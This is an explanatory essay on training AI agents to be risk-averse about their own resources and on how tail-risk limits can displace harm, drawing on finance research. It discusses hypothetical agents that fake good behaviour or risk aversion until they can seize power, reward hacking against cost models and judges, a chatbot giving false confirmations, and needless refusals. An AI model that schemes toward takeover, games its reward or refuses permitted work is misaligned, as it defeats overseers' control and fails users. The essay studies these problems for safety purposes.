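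One of the proposed training methods pays the AI real money for ordinary training tasks. It sets the payment so that a higher average reward always means a higher expected utility. For example, if rewards R run from 0 to 0.98, a payment of −100 × ln(1 − R) dollars has a utility of exactly R. A reward of 0.5 earns $69 and a reward of 0.98 earns $391. Training can then maximise the plain average reward, and the AI will choose between risky and safe ways of earning money as a CARA agent would.

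### Why cautious training needn't produce a cautious agent

Training on an average could in principle produce a risk-averse agent, and training on the lower tail can produce one that isn't, because agents with very different aims can get the same scores in training. Suppose one coding agent wants to do its job, and another wants to control as many computers as possible but behaves well while it waits for an opportunity. Training on the lower tail might teach either agent to avoid failing tests without changing how it would respond to a real chance to seize power.

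An agent might also learn to apply CVaR to its own wealth, but that would be the wrong kind of caution. At the 5 per cent level, a 50 per cent chance of $100 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent would prefer a sure dollar. Yet a 96 per cent chance of owning the universe has a CVaR of a fifth of the universe, because successes make up one-fifth of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. The agent would steal small sums when that was safe, and would rebel once it was 96 per cent sure of winning. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 and a guaranteed $800 would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97 per cent.

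Risk aversion in resources also does not prevent most ordinary failures. An agent could be very careful with its own money and still delete customer records by mistake. The proposal targets deliberate attempts to take power.

### Training models to turn down gambles

Recent models don't seem to be getting more cautious by themselves. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29, and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49. The last figure counts as risk-neutral in this test because the sure amounts were whole numbers. The researchers think newer models more often just calculate the expected value, whatever is at stake.

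Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as it was more risk-averse and its answers depended more on how the researchers presented the choice. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose. All the gambles had even odds, so these results provide little evidence about how the models would treat a small chance of an enormous gain or loss.

Training can change these choices. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on imaginary gambles with astronomically high stakes. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2 per cent of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70 per cent, and direct preference optimisation to 52 per cent. The researchers consider these results too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe.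 A model that turns down only 70 per cent of its chances to take over the world will soon accept one if it gets many.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried training models with a description of a character instead of examples of correct choices. They gave a copy of each model a written description that began by saying the copy was risk-averse about its own resources. The original model learned to respond as the copy did, without seeing the description. The training prompts were open-ended situations, not menus of numbered gambles like those in the test.

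On the standard test, two Gemma models learned the character almost fully, while two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for example by making the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen students made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained directly on the standard test. With Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

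All four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, which was unintended. Dhoot and colleagues warn against using such training as a safety measure before researchers understand side effects like this one. Both studies mainly asked models about imaginary resources, which is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could gain real power.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics object that this kind of risk aversion conflicts with reasonable final aims. An AI that wanted to solve a hard scientific problem or negotiate a treaty would sometimes have to risk resources to gain more. Forethought replies that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources. Similarly, most hedge fund traders dislike risking their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's. Risk aversion would also be a backup, while developers would still try to give the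 AI good aims.

The reply works for an AI that cares about following instructions within limits, but not for every good aim an AI might have. Under this utility function, no gain can add more than 1 to the utility of an AI that starts with nothing, while a loss of $1,000 lowers it by about 22,000. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was this cautious might refuse to take a hugely beneficial action because of a tiny risk of a terrible future. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate, and advises companies not to combine CARA with unlimited welfare maximisation.

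Another objection is that developers can pay only for work they can judge. They would badly want help with AI safety research, where a plausible plan may contain a flaw they can't see. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can evaluate the work, and auditing parts of it in the meantime. In the earlier example, a promise of $633 in five years would be enough. Delayed payment would work if the AI thought good research was more likely to earn the payment than bad research was to go unnoticed. But an AI much better at research than its judges could reasonably doubt that.

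Some critics think that risk-averse AIs would wait until rebellion was almost certain to succeed. A bolder AI might rebel too early and fail, which would give the world much clearer evidence of danger than a private deal with a cautious AI could. Supporters of risk aversion answer that the bolder AI might also succeed. They would rather pay a cautious AI to reveal its goals, for example by letting it spend a small sum as it likes, and use its work to make later systems safer. That seems the better option, provided the AI really is cautious and its developers act on what they learn.

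Outsiders could offer payments too. A CARA agent would turn down a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe from a stranger if it had a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developers. But the same preference means that a stranger could bribe the agent with a few hundred dollars if it trusted the stranger more than its developers. The developers would therefore need a long record of keeping their promises.

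The most serious doubt is whether the training would work on an AI that already had long-term goals. Such an AI could pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real chance to take over. Forethought hopes that models will learn risk aversion before they can do this, and notes that 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Developers could also train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes of up to $100,000, but they can't safely include a real chance to take over the world in either.

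## Where harm goes when a tail is restricted

The company with the coding agent limits deletions of customer records, and training reduces them from ten per thousand jobs to one. If the agent does this by first copying every database to an unsecured server, and three of those copies leak per thousand jobs, then leaks have replaced some of the harm from deletions. This is *displacement*, in which a fall in the harm a criterion measures is wholly or partly offset by a rise in harm it doesn't measure.

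To detect it, we need two models trained in the same way except for the limit, and a measure of harm that played no part in training. Call the measured harm M and all other harm U, and put both in the same units. Then

displaced share = (rise in U) / (fall in M)

If a leak is as bad as a deletion, the displaced share is 3/9, or a third, and total harm has still fallen from ten to four. At a share of 1, the limit hasn't reduced total harm, and above 1 it has increased it. If there are no leaks and the agent just works more slowly, the share is zero and the company has traded speed for safety. If the agent was already leaking three databases per thousand jobs before the limit, those leaks aren't displaced harm, because the limit failed to prevent them but didn't cause them.

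Researchers can look for displacement by having an independent judge assess the responses whose training score improved. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a measure of this kind, with a judge used only after training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends also reporting the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour persists once developers close the loophole.

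### An investor with a VaR limit

The clearest formal case comes from finance. In 1998 regulators began letting large banks use value at risk (VaR) to set their capital reserves. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out how an investor who maximises expected utility would respond to a VaR limit.

A hypothetical investor has $100 and buys claims that each pay $1 in one of three states of the economy. The middling and bad states are equally likely, but a claim on the bad state costs more because money is scarce then. The investor's utility is the logarithm of final wealth, and the VaR limit allows at most a 10 per cent chance of ending with less than $90.

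| State | Probability | Price of a $1 claim | Wealth with no limit | Wealth with VaR limit | Wealth with limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | $0.60 | $133.33 | $128.15 | $121.67 |
| Middling | 10% | $0.15 | $66.67 | $90.00 | $90.00 |
| Bad | 10% | $0.25 | $40.00 | $38.44 | $54.00 |

With no limit, the investor ends below $90 in two states, which together have a 20 per cent chance. Raising either one to $90 would satisfy the rule. This would take another $3.50 worth of claims in the middling state or $12.50 in the bad one, so the investor chooses the middling state. Some of the money comes from the bad state, where a smaller loss would not help meet the VaR limit. The shortfall below $90 there grows from $50 to $51.56.

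Basak and Shapiro prove more generally that the investor leaves uninsured exactly the states that are most expensive to insure, up to the permitted probability, and loses more in them than an investor with no limit would. If the market falls to a point where the outcome could still be middling or bad, the investor may also gamble by holding more stocks than an unconstrained one would, hoping to get back above the floor.

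The extra loss is small, though. In the example, the average shortfall falls by $2.33 in the middling state and rises by 16 cents in the bad state, so about 7 per cent of the reduction is displaced to the bad state. In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, losses in the worst states were 1 to 10 per cent larger than with no limit. Their much higher figure, that losses under VaR may be two to ten times as large, compares VaR with their proposed replacement. A regulator who worries mainly about bank failures would still dislike a rule that makes the largest losses any larger.

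Their replacement limits the expected loss below the floor, with each loss weighted by today's cost of insuring against it. The last column of the table shows the result for a limit of $9. The investor now has a reason to reduce the loss in the bad state, and does so by giving up money in the good state.

### Does a better risk measure solve it?

Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, object that the earlier models fix the limit at the start, while banks re-evaluate VaR as conditions change. In their model, which includes re-evaluation, a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained one and is less likely to suffer an extreme loss. Basak and Shapiro had reported that many of their own results still hold when the limit applies repeatedly, so the limit's effect seems to depend on how the re-evaluation is done.

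Switching to CVaR doesn't reliably help. *Risk management with weighted VaR* (Wei, 2018) finds that limits on either VaR or CVaR can lead investors to lose more when losses occur. A likely reason is that CVaR weights a dollar of loss the same in all equally likely states within the tail, so an investor can reduce losses in states where insurance is cheap and accept larger ones where it is expensive.

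The problem is much worse for a trader who doesn't bear the full loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, point out that a trader who bankrupts a bank loses only a job and a reputation. They prove that in many standard market models, a CVaR limit doesn't reduce the utility such a trader can achieve.

To see how, imagine a crash with a probability of one in a thousand, and buyers who will pay 5 cents for a claim to $1 if it happens. A trader who sells 1,000 claims and keeps the $50 makes $50 in 999 cases out of a thousand and loses $950 in the other. CVaR at 5 per cent is

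(0.001 × (−950) + 0.049 × 50) / 0.05 = $30

so even the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is a profit. A trader who sells a million times as many claims has a CVaR of $30 million and a possible loss of $950 million. No CVaR limit at this level will ever stop the trade, because doubling a position doubles its CVaR.

In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) identify the central fault as that proportionality, which is one of the four properties that define a coherent measure. Under fairly mild conditions, a limit on expected utility does work if the penalty grows faster than the loss. With squared losses, for example, doubling the trade quadruples the penalty but only doubles the gain. The result assumes that traders can buy or sell any quantity at a fixed price. With realistic option prices, whether the CVaR limit failed depended heavily on the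 probability model.

A VaR limit has a slightly different effect on a company whose owners keep only the surplus. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) finds that the limit generally makes complete default less likely. In the worst states, however, the company still ends with nothing, as it would have without the limit, so by the test above the limit did not reach that harm.

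### From investors to trained policies

Part of the investor's problem also arises in AI training. A rule that counts violations penalises each one equally, however severe, so it rewards preventing the easiest ones first. If the coding agent is allowed to cause serious data loss in at most 1 per cent of jobs, and small databases are quick to back up, training could teach it to protect those and leave the largest ones unprotected.

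AI agents can have limited liability too. An agent with pass-or-fail rewards scores 0 for a failed job whether or not it also destroyed the customer's records. Basak and Shapiro's investor still cares about losing money in the bad state, which keeps the displaced share low. An agent has no such incentive to limit a harm that its reward leaves out.

The fixed budget applies less well to AI training. An investor who spends a dollar on one state can't spend it on another, but a policy uses the same parameters in every situation. Learning to ask for confirmation before deleting anything, for example, may prevent both small and large losses. The investor also knows the probability and price of every state, whereas a policy learns from samples that may not include the worst states. It can't deliberately leave those states unprotected, but it may still neglect them.

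The theorem shows that displacement can happen under a perfectly understood rule, but it gives no estimate of how much to expect from a language model. In the closest experiment, Chittepu and colleagues found that the version of RAD that weights a single quantile of cost had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, but a much lower one than the starting model.

### Needless refusals

A chatbot can reduce its measured harm by refusing more requests. Needlessly refusing to tell a joke makes it less useful, which is part of the ordinary trade-off between harm and usefulness. But refusing to tell a parent whether the pills a child has swallowed are dangerous may itself do harm. A cost model that counts every refusal as safe captures neither the lost usefulness nor the harm.

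XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful ones. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, people judged the responses of two models trained with safety limits:

| Training method | Harmless prompts answered, out of 250 | Harmful prompts refused, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 | 179 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 225 | 191 |

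The second model refused more of the harmful requests and slightly fewer of the harmless ones, so its better safety didn't come from refusing everything that sounded alarming. But both models failed to answer about a tenth of the harmless prompts properly, and because the comparison includes no model trained without a limit, we can't tell how many of those failures the limits caused. Both models are small, and the leading chatbots may behave differently.

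Overcaution can also hide harm when very guarded answers offset harmful ones in an average, an effect Peng and colleagues found and which is known here as safety compensation. One remedy is to limit needless refusals separately. *CAPO* (2026), a method for improving the written instructions given to an AI agent, allows separate limits for safety and needless refusals, each measured on its own set of prompts. The sets must be separate because needless refusals can't occur in a test made up of harmful requests. Developers could do the same in a constrained MDP.

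### The cost model as a second proxy

A safety limit usually depends on a learned cost model, which has blind spots too. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model passed only 94 of them, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe.

The cost model seems to react to alarming words. Its unsafe classifications included a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, and even a refusal that called an attack on government databases dangerous and unethical. Training may be part of the cause. Five responses to a prompt produce ten pairs to compare but only five safety labels. When both responses in a pair are harmless, training still pushes the less safe one towards a higher cost, and enough of these comparisons can outweigh its "safe" label.

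A policy trained against such a model could learn to avoid the words while still giving harmful responses, but the check doesn't show this. Nearly all the errors found were false alarms, and when the Safe RLHF cost model passed a response, people agreed 91.5 per cent of the time. The researchers' own cost model did about as well, at 90.8 per cent, while passing 786 responses. The comparison also somewhat favours their model, since they wrote the test set and the labelling rule.

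The same data allow a rough test for exploitation. If the new policy had learned to fool its cost model, that model should miss harmful responses from the new policy more often than those from another policy. The new cost model wrongly passed 56 of 898 responses from the new policy (6.2 per cent) and 72 of 786 from the Safe RLHF policy (9.2 per cent). This is the opposite of what exploitation would produce, though the new policy may have written fewer harmful responses.

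*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) removes the cost model's errors altogether. An ordinary agent in a small simulated world learned to cover up dirt instead of delivering it, for a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The researchers then trained another agent with a cost equal to the exact gap between the two rewards. It stopped hiding dirt and earned a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. With a cost like that,

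proxy reward − cost = true reward

so at a penalty weight of 1, constrained training is just training on the true reward. A designer who could write down that cost would hardly need the proxy.

A real judge's accuracy matters a great deal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a paper on checking AI safety judges before developers use them as rewards, cites an experiment in which a model was trained against a fixed judge that graded whether answers were correct. How deeply the model exploited the judge depended on the judge's accuracy. Checking accuracy before training isn't enough, because training changes the responses the judge has to grade. Developers would need to repeat the check on the responses the model has learned to produce.

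### After the episode ends

Harm that occurs after the last reward doesn't affect training. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so the booking chatbot could get a good rating for a false confirmation long before a real user would find out at the airport that it was false. The researchers also warn that feedback can be short-sighted, since people may approve of advice whose effects appear only much later.

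These experiments show that harm can build up outside the scored conversation, but the false confirmations appeared under ordinary training, with no limit on the tail. The filtering experiment comes closer to showing displacement. In it, the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, though this new harm was milder.

A limit on each episode could also push harm into the next one. If the coding agent has a strict time limit for each job, it can save a few minutes by leaving its temporary files behind, and the disk is then full when a later job runs. Scoring a month of work as one episode would count the full disk, but it would also give trainers far fewer samples and make it harder to work out which of thousands of actions filled the disk.

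Harm can also fall on people who never use the system. Finance again has the more developed theory, but its results conflict. When Basak and Shapiro added investors with VaR limits to a model of the whole market, prices became more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones, which affects every other investor. In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg built on that model and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility, with some undesirable exceptions. There is little evidence that a tail limit on an AI system shifts harm to later episodes or bystanders. A good test would be to train agents with and without the limit, then follow the same users and the people around them for months.

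### When harm fell on independent tests

In several experiments, including those on Safe RLHF and RAD, harm decreased on independent measures as well as on the one used in training. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, people compared the new method's model with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model less harmful on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. They also preferred it for helpfulness, by 602 to 503.

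These results are evidence against the idea that restricting measured harm merely moves it elsewhere. They also show why the judge has to be independent. On 120 *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving, the newer method reduced the number of unsafe answers from 98 to 14, according to its own cost model. Human evaluators compared answers to different prompts and were asked a different question, but their judgments suggest a much smaller advantage.

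The successful cases share three features. The harm was frequent, so training had plenty of examples to learn from. In the Safe RLHF and RAD experiments, the starting models gave unsafe answers to around half of the test prompts. People had labelled that kind of harm directly, and the independent judges looked for much the same kind. The harm was also visible in the text of a single response, so a judge didn't have to know what the user did next. The leaked databases would lack the last two features, because nobody had labelled leaks as harmful and the copying would look like a sensible backup.
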